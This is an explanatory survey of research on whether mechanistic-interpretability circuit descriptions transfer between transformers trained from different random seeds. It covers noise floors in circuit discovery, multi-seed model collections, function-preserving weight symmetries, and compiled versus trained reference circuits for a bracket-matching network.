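# Transferring circuit descriptions between neural networks trained from different random seeds

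## What it means to transfer a circuit description between training runs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of the work is finding circuits. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour. For example, when a language model reads "the cat sat, and then the cat", it tends to complete the repetition by predicting "sat", and researchers have traced this behaviour to pairs of components in particular layers.

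Each such description comes from one trained network. Training starts from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and goes through the data in a random order, and a single number, the seed, usually fixes both. Training the same design on the same data from another seed produces a network with much the same average performance, but its weights bear no obvious resemblance to the first network's. The circuit description may not hold in the second network, because a different component may do the same job or the network may complete repetitions by some other method. If descriptions do carry over, researchers can explain one run carefully and check the others with little work, instead of starting over after every retraining.

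### Transformers, circuits and ablation

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation that follows in terms of the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, this vector equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

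Layers alternate between two kinds, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own rule for which earlier tokens to take information from and what to take from them. An MLP layer works on one token at a time, passing its vector through a wide row of simple units called neurons and adding the result back to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. According to its model card, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, a small open language model, has 12 layers of each kind, 12 heads in every attention layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers.

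The circuit for completing repetitions needs two heads. A head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer attends to the position marked "preceded by cat", which holds "sat", and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues named the later head an induction head and found that it develops only in models with at least two attention layers.

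To test whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers switch it off and see what changes. Mean ablation does this by replacing the component's output with its average over a dataset. Suppose a head writes a single number to the residual stream (a real one writes hundreds). On three prompts it writes 1, 2 and 6, so under mean ablation it writes the mean, 3, every time. If the network's loss (its prediction error) on these prompts rises from 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.9, 0.7 and 1.4, the average loss rises from 0.5 to 1.0. The head's component effect is this increase, 0.5. Using the mean usually disrupts the network less than using zero, because later layers may depend on the head always writing something near 3. However, a head whose output never varies gets a component effect of zero, even if later layers depend on it. Many tools for finding circuits use a related method, patching, which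 replaces the component's output with its value on an altered prompt. For example, if the behaviour is choosing a singular verb, "The book on the table" might be changed to "The books on the table".

### The universality hypothesis

The expectation that circuits recur across networks goes back to work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The last was universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve. They had seen curve detectors in four families of image network, along with detectors for a boundary between coarse and fine texture. They called this evidence "anecdotal" and said that better evidence would require characterising several features, showing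 that those same features, and not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. If universality held in the strongest sense, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing. They also allowed for intermediate cases.

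*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that there are common principles, which each model implements in a somewhat arbitrary way. The paper's results supported the weak form. Small networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups always learned an algorithm from the same family, but its components varied with the seed.

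Two runs that differ only in their seed are the easiest case for universality, so if circuits fail to recur between them, the strong form is false. Finding the same circuits in both runs would not show that they also recur with a different architecture or different data. Under the weak form, a description that names particular heads would have to be replaced by a template that states which parts every run shares and leaves blanks for the parts that depend on the seed.

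### Training seeds, discovery seeds and SAE seeds

In this literature, "seed" can refer to three different random choices, and a researcher who confuses them cannot tell what caused a difference between two results. Changing the training seed produces a second network. Changing the seed of a circuit-discovery procedure affects only the search, for instance which prompts the researcher samples. The third seed sets the initial weights of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that researchers train to express a network's activations as sparse sums of feature directions. Two SAEs trained on the same network from different seeds can therefore learn different features. When the features found in two separately trained networks differ, part of the cause may be the SAEs.

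The discovery seed strongly affects which circuit is found. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) repeated the search for circuits in fixed networks (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B). It used edge attribution patching and its variants, which estimate from gradients how much the output would change if a connection carried its value from an altered prompt, and keep the connections with the largest effects. The study drew 100 resampled versions of each prompt set and compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean index was 0.561 over all models and tasks. For two circuits of 100 connections each, that means about 72 shared connections. The circuits also reproduced the full network's behaviour poorly, giving a different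 answer on 44 per cent of inputs on average.

Settings could matter even more than prompts. Using the instruction-tuned Llama on a task of completing a range of years, Méloux and colleagues changed how scores were combined across prompts and what replaced a removed connection. The index between the resulting circuit and the median circuit was 0.086. Some of the variation comes from the networks rather than the method. When they computed effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection still varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

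A transfer study therefore needs a noise floor, meaning the disagreement that appears when researchers repeat the whole procedure on one unchanged network. If circuits from two training runs overlap at 0.5, and circuits from repeated analyses of a single network overlap at 0.56, then the two runs show nearly all the agreement that the method could have detected, even though 0.5 is well below a perfect score of 1. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean index of 0.8 under resampling, or about 89 shared connections in 100, as the minimum for a stable circuit.

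It is not yet clear how far better methods can lower the floor. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to a flaw in the most widely used variant. That variant moves the input in small steps from the altered prompt to the original, averages the gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the total change in the connection's activation. This gives every step equal weight, even though the activation may change a lot in one step and barely at all in the next. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step's gradient by the change in activation during that step. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, their circuits overlapped at least as much as the older method's.

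Rewording the prompts is harder to deal with. In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues had measured a much milder effect, an index of 0.799 under paraphrase. However, they did not paraphrase the agreement task, and they compared circuits averaged over whole prompt sets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. It is safer to use the same templates on every run, because otherwise a change of wording could be mistaken for a change of mechanism.

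Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, leave unstable components out of the circuit. They delete examples at random, rerun the search many times and keep a component only if a large enough share of the searches includes it. With a voting threshold of 0.9 and a deletion probability of 0.9, their formula guarantees that the components that pass will stay in the circuit under up to four edits to the examples. This gives a smaller and more stable description to carry to another run, although the guarantee does not cover retraining.

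Méloux and colleagues distinguish the instability they measured from non-identifiability, where several different circuits explain a behaviour equally well and even unlimited data would not single one out. In that case, a search of the second network might return a different circuit even though the reference circuit is also present. This is one reason to test the reference description directly on the second network instead of discovering a new circuit there and comparing the two.

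### The steps of a transfer and the levels of comparison

A transfer begins with a reference specification, which is a description of the circuit written by hand or taken from one trained run. A circuit for handling repeated text might be described as head 3 of layer 2 adding information about the previous token at each position, and head 7 of layer 5 using that information. This description would probably fail if copied word for word to another run, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The researcher first has to remove such differences, which do not affect function. Elhage and colleagues describe a subtler example, in which rotating the residual stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

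Next, the researcher aligns the second run with the reference, using either the weights or the activations on shared prompts. This produces a list of counterparts. For example, head 3 of layer 2 in the reference might correspond to head 9 of layer 2 in the new run. The researcher uses the list to make predictions. If ablating the reference head raises the loss by 0.5, ablating its counterpart should raise it by about 0.5. The researcher then ablates the counterpart, measures the prediction error, and compares it with the noise floor and with the error of a simple baseline, such as predicting the same average effect for every head.

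Whether the transfer succeeds depends on the level at which one compares the runs. Even in behaviour, the most superficial level, runs agree only partly. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, with two outliers among the largest models, but the runs agreed less on individual answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, settled at about 0.5. If the answers spread evenly over four options, two runs with that kappa would choose the same option on roughly 62 per cent of questions. A circuit description carried over unchanged could not account for both runs' answers on the remaining questions.

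Weights are the strictest level of comparison. If reordering heads and rotating the residual stream makes two runs' weights identical, the runs match at every other level too. Otherwise, they can match at one level and differ at another. Both might use the same algorithm to complete repetitions, marking predecessors and then looking up the marks, while one run has a single marking head and the other has two that can substitute for each other. Ablating one marking head would then damage the first run and barely affect the second, so a prediction about component effects would fail. Runs can also match at the level of features. Both might represent "this text is in French" as a direction in the residual stream, and a rotation might map one direction onto the other, even though different components write it in each run.

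These levels also address a concern that Méloux and colleagues raise about the Jaccard index, which counts all connections equally and so might miss a stable core with a fluctuating periphery. Comparing component effects gives the core more weight, because a component with a small effect adds little to the error as long as its predicted effect is also small.

### Public sets of repeated runs

Training a language model many times over is expensive, and most of this research relies on a few public collections.

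| Collection | Networks | Runs | What the seed varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | Pythia language models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 per size | Starting weights and data together; six extra runs at 160 million vary one of the two |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base, 12 layers | 25 | Starting weights and order of the data |
| Stanford GPT-2 runs | GPT-2 Small and Medium (124 and 355 million parameters) | 5 per size | Random seed of the run |

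In PolyPythias, the seed affects both the order and the contents of the training sequences. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the training code shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each run is trained on sequences that no other run uses. The extra runs at 160 million parameters make it possible to separate the effects of the data seed from those of the starting weights. According to the notes in EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* collection, three of these runs differ from the original only in the data seed, and three only in the seed for the starting weights. The same collection lists models trained on deduplicated data in place of the expected original runs at 14 and 31 million parameters. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* confirms that this model was trained only on deduplicated text, so a researcher who treats it as another seed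 also changes the data.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released the MultiBERTs, encoders that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, because most published findings about BERT rested on one set of weights. *The MultiBERTs* distinguishes the artifact, a particular trained network, from the procedure that produced it, and offers a statistical method for making claims about the procedure. The method repeatedly resamples both the runs and the test examples with replacement, recomputes the average each time and uses the spread of those averages as the uncertainty. Likewise, a study that tests a circuit description on two runs with 10,000 prompts has measured those two runs precisely but has sampled the training procedure only twice.

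Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2021) released the GPT-2 runs with more than 600 intermediate checkpoints each. The training text was OpenWebText, according to the center's *Download Models*. The largest network in all three collections has 410 million parameters, so evidence from these collections concerns small models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 design, but the group that trained them had not released them.

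### What could justify extending a claim

Finding that a circuit description holds in ten training runs does not by itself show that it will hold in an eleventh. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) treats generalizing to new networks as a problem of inferring from a sample to a population. Each trained network is an instance, defined by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A claim about other instances needs a stated population and a reason to think the studied instances represent it. That reason should come from factors known to shape mechanisms, chiefly the three above. Runs that share architecture and data but differ in seed are arguably the simplest population to study.

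Trott proposes five senses in which two networks can have "the same" circuit. The correspondence is functional if components in both networks fit the same functional definition, wherever they are. It is positional if the components are in the same layer or at the same relative depth, and developmental if they form at a similar point in training. It is relational if they interact with other components in a similar way, as induction heads do with previous-token heads. It is configurational if they occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space. For induction heads, earlier work supports every kind of correspondence except the configurational one.

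Trott concedes that a functional match is probably the only kind strictly necessary, and defends the other kinds as ways to describe differences and raise confidence in a match. That defence seems right, because a functional match can easily occur by chance. In a network with 144 heads, at least one head will fit a loose definition of "attends to the previous token" in almost any run. The match is much less likely to be an accident if the head also forms at the expected time and passes its output to the expected component.

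Another objection is that automated tools will soon find circuits from scratch in every network, making generalisation unnecessary. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for how those circuits resemble one another, and that being able to say what makes two networks alike is itself a sign of progress. A more practical problem is that circuit discovery is unstable, so a separate search on each network would introduce new noise.

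Trott's scheme does not specify how close a correspondence must be, which has to be judged from measured errors and noise floors. Some of the five kinds of correspondence can also hold without the others. In Trott's trial, for example, heads that attend to the preceding token formed at nearly the same point in training across seeds, but not reliably in the same layer.

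## Weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged

The most direct way to compare two runs is to subtract one run's weights from the other's, entry by entry. The differences can be large even when both networks compute exactly the same function, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the strictest kind of symmetry as a change of weights that leaves the output the same on every possible input. If such a change can remove a difference between two runs, that difference does not affect how the networks work.

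Most symmetries of a transformer multiply one weight matrix by a matrix S and the next by the inverse of S. S and its inverse cancel if the operation between the two weight matrices commutes with S, meaning that applying S before the operation gives the same result as applying it afterwards. Different operations commute with different matrices, so each part of a transformer has its own symmetries.

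### Reordering and rescaling neurons

An MLP layer takes a vector x and computes

φ(x W_in + b) W_out

Vectors are rows here, so matrices multiply them from the right. Each column of W_in holds one neuron's incoming weights, b holds the biases, and each row of W_out holds one neuron's outgoing weights. The activation function φ acts on each neuron separately.

Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing the weights with W_in P, b P and PᵀW_out reorders the neurons. Because φ applies the same function to each neuron, φ(zP) = φ(z)P, so P cancels with Pᵀ and the output is unchanged. A layer with 256 neurons has 256! equivalent orders, a number with 507 digits.

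Some activation functions allow further weight changes. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The two networks below each have two inputs, two ReLU neurons, no biases and one output.

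| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of the first neuron | 1, −1 | 1, 2 |
| Incoming weights of the second neuron | 2, 4 | 3, −3 |
| Outgoing weights of the two neurons | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

On the input (3, 1), A's neurons output 2 and 10, so A outputs 6 × 2 + 1 × 10 = 22. B's neurons output 5 and 6, so B outputs 2 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 22. On the input (1, 2), A's first neuron receives −1 and outputs 0, and its second outputs 10, so A outputs 10. B's neurons output 5 and 0, so B also outputs 10.

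Networks A and B give the same output for every input. A becomes B if we triple the first neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight by three, halve the second neuron's incoming weights and double its outgoing weight, and then swap the two neurons. Yet the mean squared difference between the two sets of six weights is 12.7. Replacing all of A's weights with zeros would reduce it to 9.8.

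Many transformers, including GPT-2, use GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Neurons with GELU can be reordered but not rescaled without changing the network's function. In the gated MLP layers of Llama models, each neuron multiplies a gate by a second, linear term. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one can scale the linear term's weights and divide the outgoing weights by the same factor, provided that the gate stays fixed.

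Rotations that mix neurons do not commute with ReLU. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). This is why it makes sense to match individual neurons between training runs.

### Reordering heads and changing coordinates inside them

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The score that decides how much token m attends to token n is, up to a constant factor, the dot product of m's query and n's key:

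x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The head turns the scores into proportions, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change the layer's output. A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 equivalent orders.

An attention head multiplies W_Q by W_Kᵀ with no nonlinearity between them, so different pairs of matrices with the same product give the same attention scores. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ keeps the product the same, because W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ. Similarly, W_V B and B⁻¹W_O have the same product as W_V and W_O for any invertible B. Biases on the queries, keys and values change along with their matrices. In GPT-2 small, each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, so A and B contain 4,096 free numbers each. Each head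 has 196,608 weights, so about 4 per cent of its degrees of freedom have no effect on the output.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes each head by the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O. These are the same for every choice of A and B, so neither has to be chosen.

Some common measurements do depend on which of the equivalent sets of weights a network has. Suppose a head has the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0. Doubling the first coordinate of every key and halving that of every query leaves all scores unchanged but raises the cosine similarity of the two keys to 0.6. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, apply this to a method that saves memory by discarding keys similar to other keys. Two networks with identical functions could discard different tokens. *Same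 Function, Different Gradients* explains that doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights halves the gradients of the query weights and doubles those of the key weights, so a ranking of heads by the size of their weight gradients may change.

Yao and colleagues consider the objection that a researcher has one particular network, and the angles between its keys are real facts about it. They agree, but argue that these facts should be treated as specific to that set of weights until someone shows that they are stable across seeds and training runs.

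For almost all weights, the only symmetries of a single attention layer are reordering its heads and changing coordinates inside them. According to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026), this holds when every matrix in every head has full rank and no two heads have the same query-key product. If two attention layers meet these conditions and compute the same function, they have the same number of heads, and some combination of these changes turns one into the other.

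Searches for matching weights sometimes allow only some of these changes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets and, when matching their weights, allowed only rotations and reflections inside attention heads. This excluded rescalings such as doubling the queries and halving the keys, so some of the remaining weight difference may have been removable. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, pushes the query and key matrices towards equal scale, which may keep this removable part small.

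### How rotary position embeddings narrow the choice

Many recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE) to tell a head how far apart two tokens are. RoPE groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. In the score, this places a rotation R between the two matrices that depends on the distance between the tokens:

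x_m W_Q R(m − n) W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The change of coordinates now produces A R(m − n) A⁻¹ in the middle, which equals R(m − n) at every distance only if A commutes with all of these rotations. A therefore cannot mix two pairs, because they rotate at different speeds. Yao and colleagues show that, within each pair, A may still rotate the two coordinates by some angle and stretch both by the same factor. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or 64 for a head with 64 coordinates, compared with 4,096 without RoPE. Tran and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those before, no other changes are possible.

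Position embeddings added to the token vectors, as in GPT-2, do not restrict these weight changes. RoPE does not restrict them on the value-output side either, but grouped-query attention does, because several query heads share one set of keys and values. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), which uses these symmetries to compress models, all heads in a group must then share the same change of value coordinates.

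Even the narrower freedom is enough to make cosine similarities between keys unreliable, since the stretch can differ from pair to pair.

### Rotating the residual stream

All layers share the residual stream, so a change of coordinates there must be the same throughout the network. Normalisation limits which of these changes leave the network's function unchanged. Many transformers apply RMSNorm to the residual stream vector before each layer. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, called a gain.

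Rotation commutes with the division because it does not change a vector's length, but it does not commute with the gains. For example, leaving the division aside, gains of 2 and 1 turn (3, 4) into (6, 4). If a quarter turn first takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), the gains make this (−8, 3), and turning back gives (3, 8) instead of (6, 4).

Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights solves this problem. Multiplying the entries of a vector by gains g and then applying a matrix W has the same effect as applying diag(g)W, where diag(g) is the diagonal matrix of gains. One can therefore set every gain to 1 and replace each matrix W that is applied to the normalised vector with diag(g)W. These matrices are W_Q, W_K and W_V in attention, W_in in an MLP, and the output matrix at the end of the network. *QuaRot* (2024), another compression method, also absorbs the rescaling into the weights before applying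 rotations.

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, whose inverse is Qᵀ. We multiply the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream by Q on the right, and every matrix that reads from it by Qᵀ on the left. In the calculation below, "norm" means RMSNorm without gains.

1. The stream holds xQ where it used to hold x.
2. The next layer computes norm(xQ)QᵀW_in = norm(x)QQᵀW_in = norm(x)W_in, exactly as before.
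3. If the layer used to write y, it now writes yQ, and the stream becomes xQ + yQ = (x + y)Q.
4. The same happens at every later layer, and the output matrix removes Q at the end.

Elhage and colleagues described rotating the residual stream, and *SliceGPT* (2024) later showed that the rotation leaves the network's function unchanged even with RMSNorm. For a stream of 768 numbers, the rotation matrix Q has 294,528 free parameters.

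GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the entries before dividing and adds a learned offset β at the end. Subtracting the mean treats one direction differently from all others, the one in which every entry is equal, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. A general rotation would move that direction. However, subtracting the mean is itself a matrix multiplication. The matrix is M = I − (1/D)J, where I is the identity matrix, D is the width of the stream and J is a square matrix of ones. With α for the gains, Theus and colleagues' identity becomes

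LayerNorm(x) = norm(xM) diag(α) + β

The residual stream is a sum, so multiplying every writing matrix and its bias by M keeps the stream's mean at zero, and no layer needs to subtract it. The gains fold into the reading matrices as before, and β folds into their biases. The resulting network uses plain RMSNorm and computes the same function, and its residual stream can be rotated freely.

The rotated weights would generally not work in the original LayerNorm network, so a researcher has to convert both runs before comparing them. Tran and colleagues note this limitation. The derivation also assumes that the network normalises each layer's input without changing the stream itself. BERT instead normalises the stream after each addition, so its gains also scale what the stream carries forward, where no neighbouring matrix can absorb them. The MultiBERTs therefore lack this full rotational symmetry.

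### Four classes of transformation

Theus and colleagues sort the allowed matrices into four classes.

| Class | Allowed matrices | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | One 1 in each row and column, zeros elsewhere | GELU neurons |
| Semi-permutation | Non-negative; columns sum to 1; at most one positive entry per row | ReLU neurons, attention heads |
| Orthogonal | Rotations and reflections | Residual stream with RMSNorm |
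| Invertible | Any matrix with an inverse | Between queries and keys; between values and outputs |

A semi-permutation can reorder units and also split one unit into several. A ReLU unit can be split because ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z). An attention head can be split into two heads with the same attention pattern, one writing 30 per cent of the original output and the other 70 per cent, because their outputs add up to the original.

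The paper presents each of the four classes as contained in the next. This is true of permutations, orthogonal matrices and invertible matrices, and the paper's appendix nests only these three. Some semi-permutations are not orthogonal. For example, a split into 0.3 and 0.7 gives a column of length 0.76, but every column of an orthogonal matrix has length 1. A split also adds units, so a network of fixed size needs a spare neuron or head for it.

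### What fixes the basis in practice

The residual stream is symmetric under rotation, so a network works equally well in any rotated set of coordinates, or basis. Training may still favour some bases over others.

Sharing embedding and output weights between networks can fix the basis. McCann trained one bracket network normally, then trained four more with the first one's embedding and output matrices frozen. Rotating the stream by Q would change the embedding W_E to W_E Q, so freezing W_E leaves only the rotations that do not move any embedding vector. If the embeddings spanned the whole stream, no rotation would be left. McCann's 40 token embeddings cannot span a 64-dimensional stream, but the frozen output matrices fix further directions. For example, all five runs read nesting depth from the stream through the same output weights. When McCann shifted the stream along the first run's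 depth direction, the effect on the other runs was about as large as on the first.

After a search over symmetries, the largest mean squared difference in any one weight matrix was about 0.5 for the runs with shared ends and about 7.5 for runs trained separately. The increase came entirely from the output matrices, which the separately trained runs did not share. Separately trained runs, such as the Pythia seeds, have no common trained embedding to keep their bases aligned.

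The optimiser can also favour certain axes. Plain gradient descent does not, because rotating the weights also rotates the gradient and every training step. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) notes that the same is true of gradient descent with momentum for rotations inside attention heads. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of that coordinate's recent gradients. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam moves about equally along both axes, in proportion to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated so that the gradient is (5, 0), it moves in proportion to (1, 0). If Adam's step rotated with the weights, it would instead be in proportion to (1.4, −0.2), which is (1, 1) in the new coordinates. RMSNorm's learned gains also act on each coordinate separately during training, although folding removes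 them later.

Adam therefore treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, but it treats all the axes alike. Swapping two axes or flipping the sign of one doesn't change how Adam trains the network. Even if each feature lined up with a single axis, the same feature could end up on different axes in two runs. In practice, Adam's effect seems too weak for reordering the axes to align the runs, because the rotations that McCann fitted between Pythia-70m runs were no closer to a permutation than random rotations would be.

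### Equivalent networks that no symmetry relates

Removing all of these symmetries does not guarantee that two equivalent networks will match. Suppose that in run A, one head marks each token with its predecessor by writing a signal of strength 4, while a second head in the same layer writes nothing. In run B, both heads attend to the previous token in the same way, and each writes the same signal at strength 2. The two layers compute the same function, but A has a head whose value-output product is zero and B does not. Changing coordinates inside a head preserves that product, and reordering only changes the heads' positions, so neither operation can turn A into B. A semi-permutation could, but only if the researcher first deleted the idle head.

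This does not contradict Tran and colleagues' theorem, because neither run meets its conditions. The idle head in A does not have full rank, and the two heads in B have the same query-key product. Weights that fit either description exactly are extremely rare, but trained networks can come close. In McCann's first bracket network, one head in the first layer tracks nesting depth and another matches bracket types, while the other two carry weaker copies of these signals. In the second layer, removing either of two heads changes the loss by less than 0.0001, even though their value-output weights are about as large as those of the heads that affect the loss more. Training barely constrains the weights of such idle heads, so these weights differ widely between runs and add to the measured distance without affecting behaviour.

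Neurons have similar exceptions. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 0 outputs zero on every input whether its bias is 0 or −1, but reordering neurons and positively rescaling weights can't turn one version into the other. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two neurons switch on at the same boundary. They also cite experiments in which further, hidden symmetries were less likely in wider networks and more likely in deeper ones.

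Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across layers for whole transformers, and they say there is generally no way to certify that a search has found the best match. Separately trained runs also do not compute exactly the same function. Two heads with different attention patterns might do the same job well enough on ordinary text but give different results on unusual inputs. If two runs' weights still differ after the best available search, the runs may or may not use different mechanisms.

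## Building a reference specification and testing it

Before comparing runs, a researcher has to choose a reference. One option is to write a program for the task and compile it into a transformer's weights. The program is short and its author knows what every part does, but training may have produced something different. The other option is to label the parts of one trained run. This reference does come from training, but it may be no easier to understand than any other network.

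### Compiling a program into weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Its values are sequences with one entry per token. An elementwise operation changes each entry separately, as an MLP layer does. For each position, a select operation picks the positions to read from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, these two operations do what an attention head does.

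For example, a program can count unclosed brackets by assigning 1 to each opening bracket and −1 to each closing bracket, averaging these values over all tokens so far, and multiplying by the number of tokens. On "(()", the average at the third token is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives one unclosed bracket. Weiss and colleagues use the same average for a looser task, in which brackets of different kinds may cross. Their program checks that the average never goes below zero and ends at zero.

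*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler works out which values each variable can take, turns elementwise operations into MLPs and select-aggregate pairs into attention heads, and places each one after the components that compute its inputs. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream. For example, a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" needs a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one marks whether the current token is "x", and one holds the fraction.

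The compiled network's circuit is fully known, so a researcher can check whether a circuit-finding tool identifies it correctly. This was the main purpose of Tracr, and Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". Using a compiled network as a reference for trained ones is more demanding, because there is no guarantee that training produces the same program.

Evidence from small tasks suggests that a trained network often solves a task differently from a program written for it. Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks and trained transformers of the size that each program needs. The best network reached more than 99.5 per cent accuracy on seven of the tasks, but its attention patterns fully matched the program's only on the task of counting how often each token occurs. For sorting, the program needs two layers, yet networks with one layer did almost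 as well. They seemed to count each token and read the sorted order off the counts, which works when there are few possible tokens. When Weiss and colleagues penalised networks for departing from the program's attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, the networks learned similar patterns and still reached over 99 per cent accuracy, so transformers can run the programs when trained to.

Even a little training can change a compiled network's method. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of a compiled sorting network by training one projection matrix and freezing everything else. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It appeared to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the original used a one-hot vector.

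A researcher cannot use accuracy to decide which program to compile. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva made 100 networks from each program, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate.

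### Using a trained run as the reference

McCann's study of bracket sequences began with a hand-written specification and a plan to compile it with Tracr. Tracr was unavailable in the offline computing environment, and McCann's post *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026) also gives a more basic reason for dropping the plan: a compiled program reflects its author's understanding of the task, and the network may do something else.

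The trained network differed from the handwritten specification, which needed only three attention heads and 15 neurons. An automated search kept six of the network's eight heads, and all 256 neurons in each MLP layer were active. Across about 220,000 inputs, the neurons of the first MLP switched on in 67,313 different combinations, and those of the second in 145,834. This looks much more like a computation spread over many neurons than one done by 15 neurons that each have a separate function.

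McCann therefore made the first trained run the reference. The procedure folds the RMSNorm gains into the neighbouring weights, separates live components from dead ones by the size of their weights, and labels directions in the residual stream by regression against task features such as nesting depth. The reference gives a value for every weight, so a mismatch with another run cannot be due to a careless or simplified description.

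However, a trained reference can include features peculiar to one run. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks with one head per layer to predict the next bracket. In most runs, the second layer's head found the opening bracket that the next closing bracket had to match. In one run, the first layer's head did this instead, and the network was about as accurate. If a researcher happened to choose that run as the reference, the typical runs would look like exceptions.

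### The bracket network and its algorithm

McCann's network has 104,448 weights. Each of its two layers has four 16-dimensional attention heads and an MLP with 256 ReLU neurons. The residual stream has 64 dimensions. The network has no biases and uses a fixed formula for position information.

The task, Dyck-3, has three kinds of bracket, and the most recently opened bracket must close first, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. At every position the network gives three outputs: the current token, the number of open brackets (capped at 8) and whether the sequence has broken a rule so far. Once the sequence breaks a rule, the correct validity output stays "invalid" until the end. The training data mixed valid sequences with random ones, with lengths from 2 to 62.

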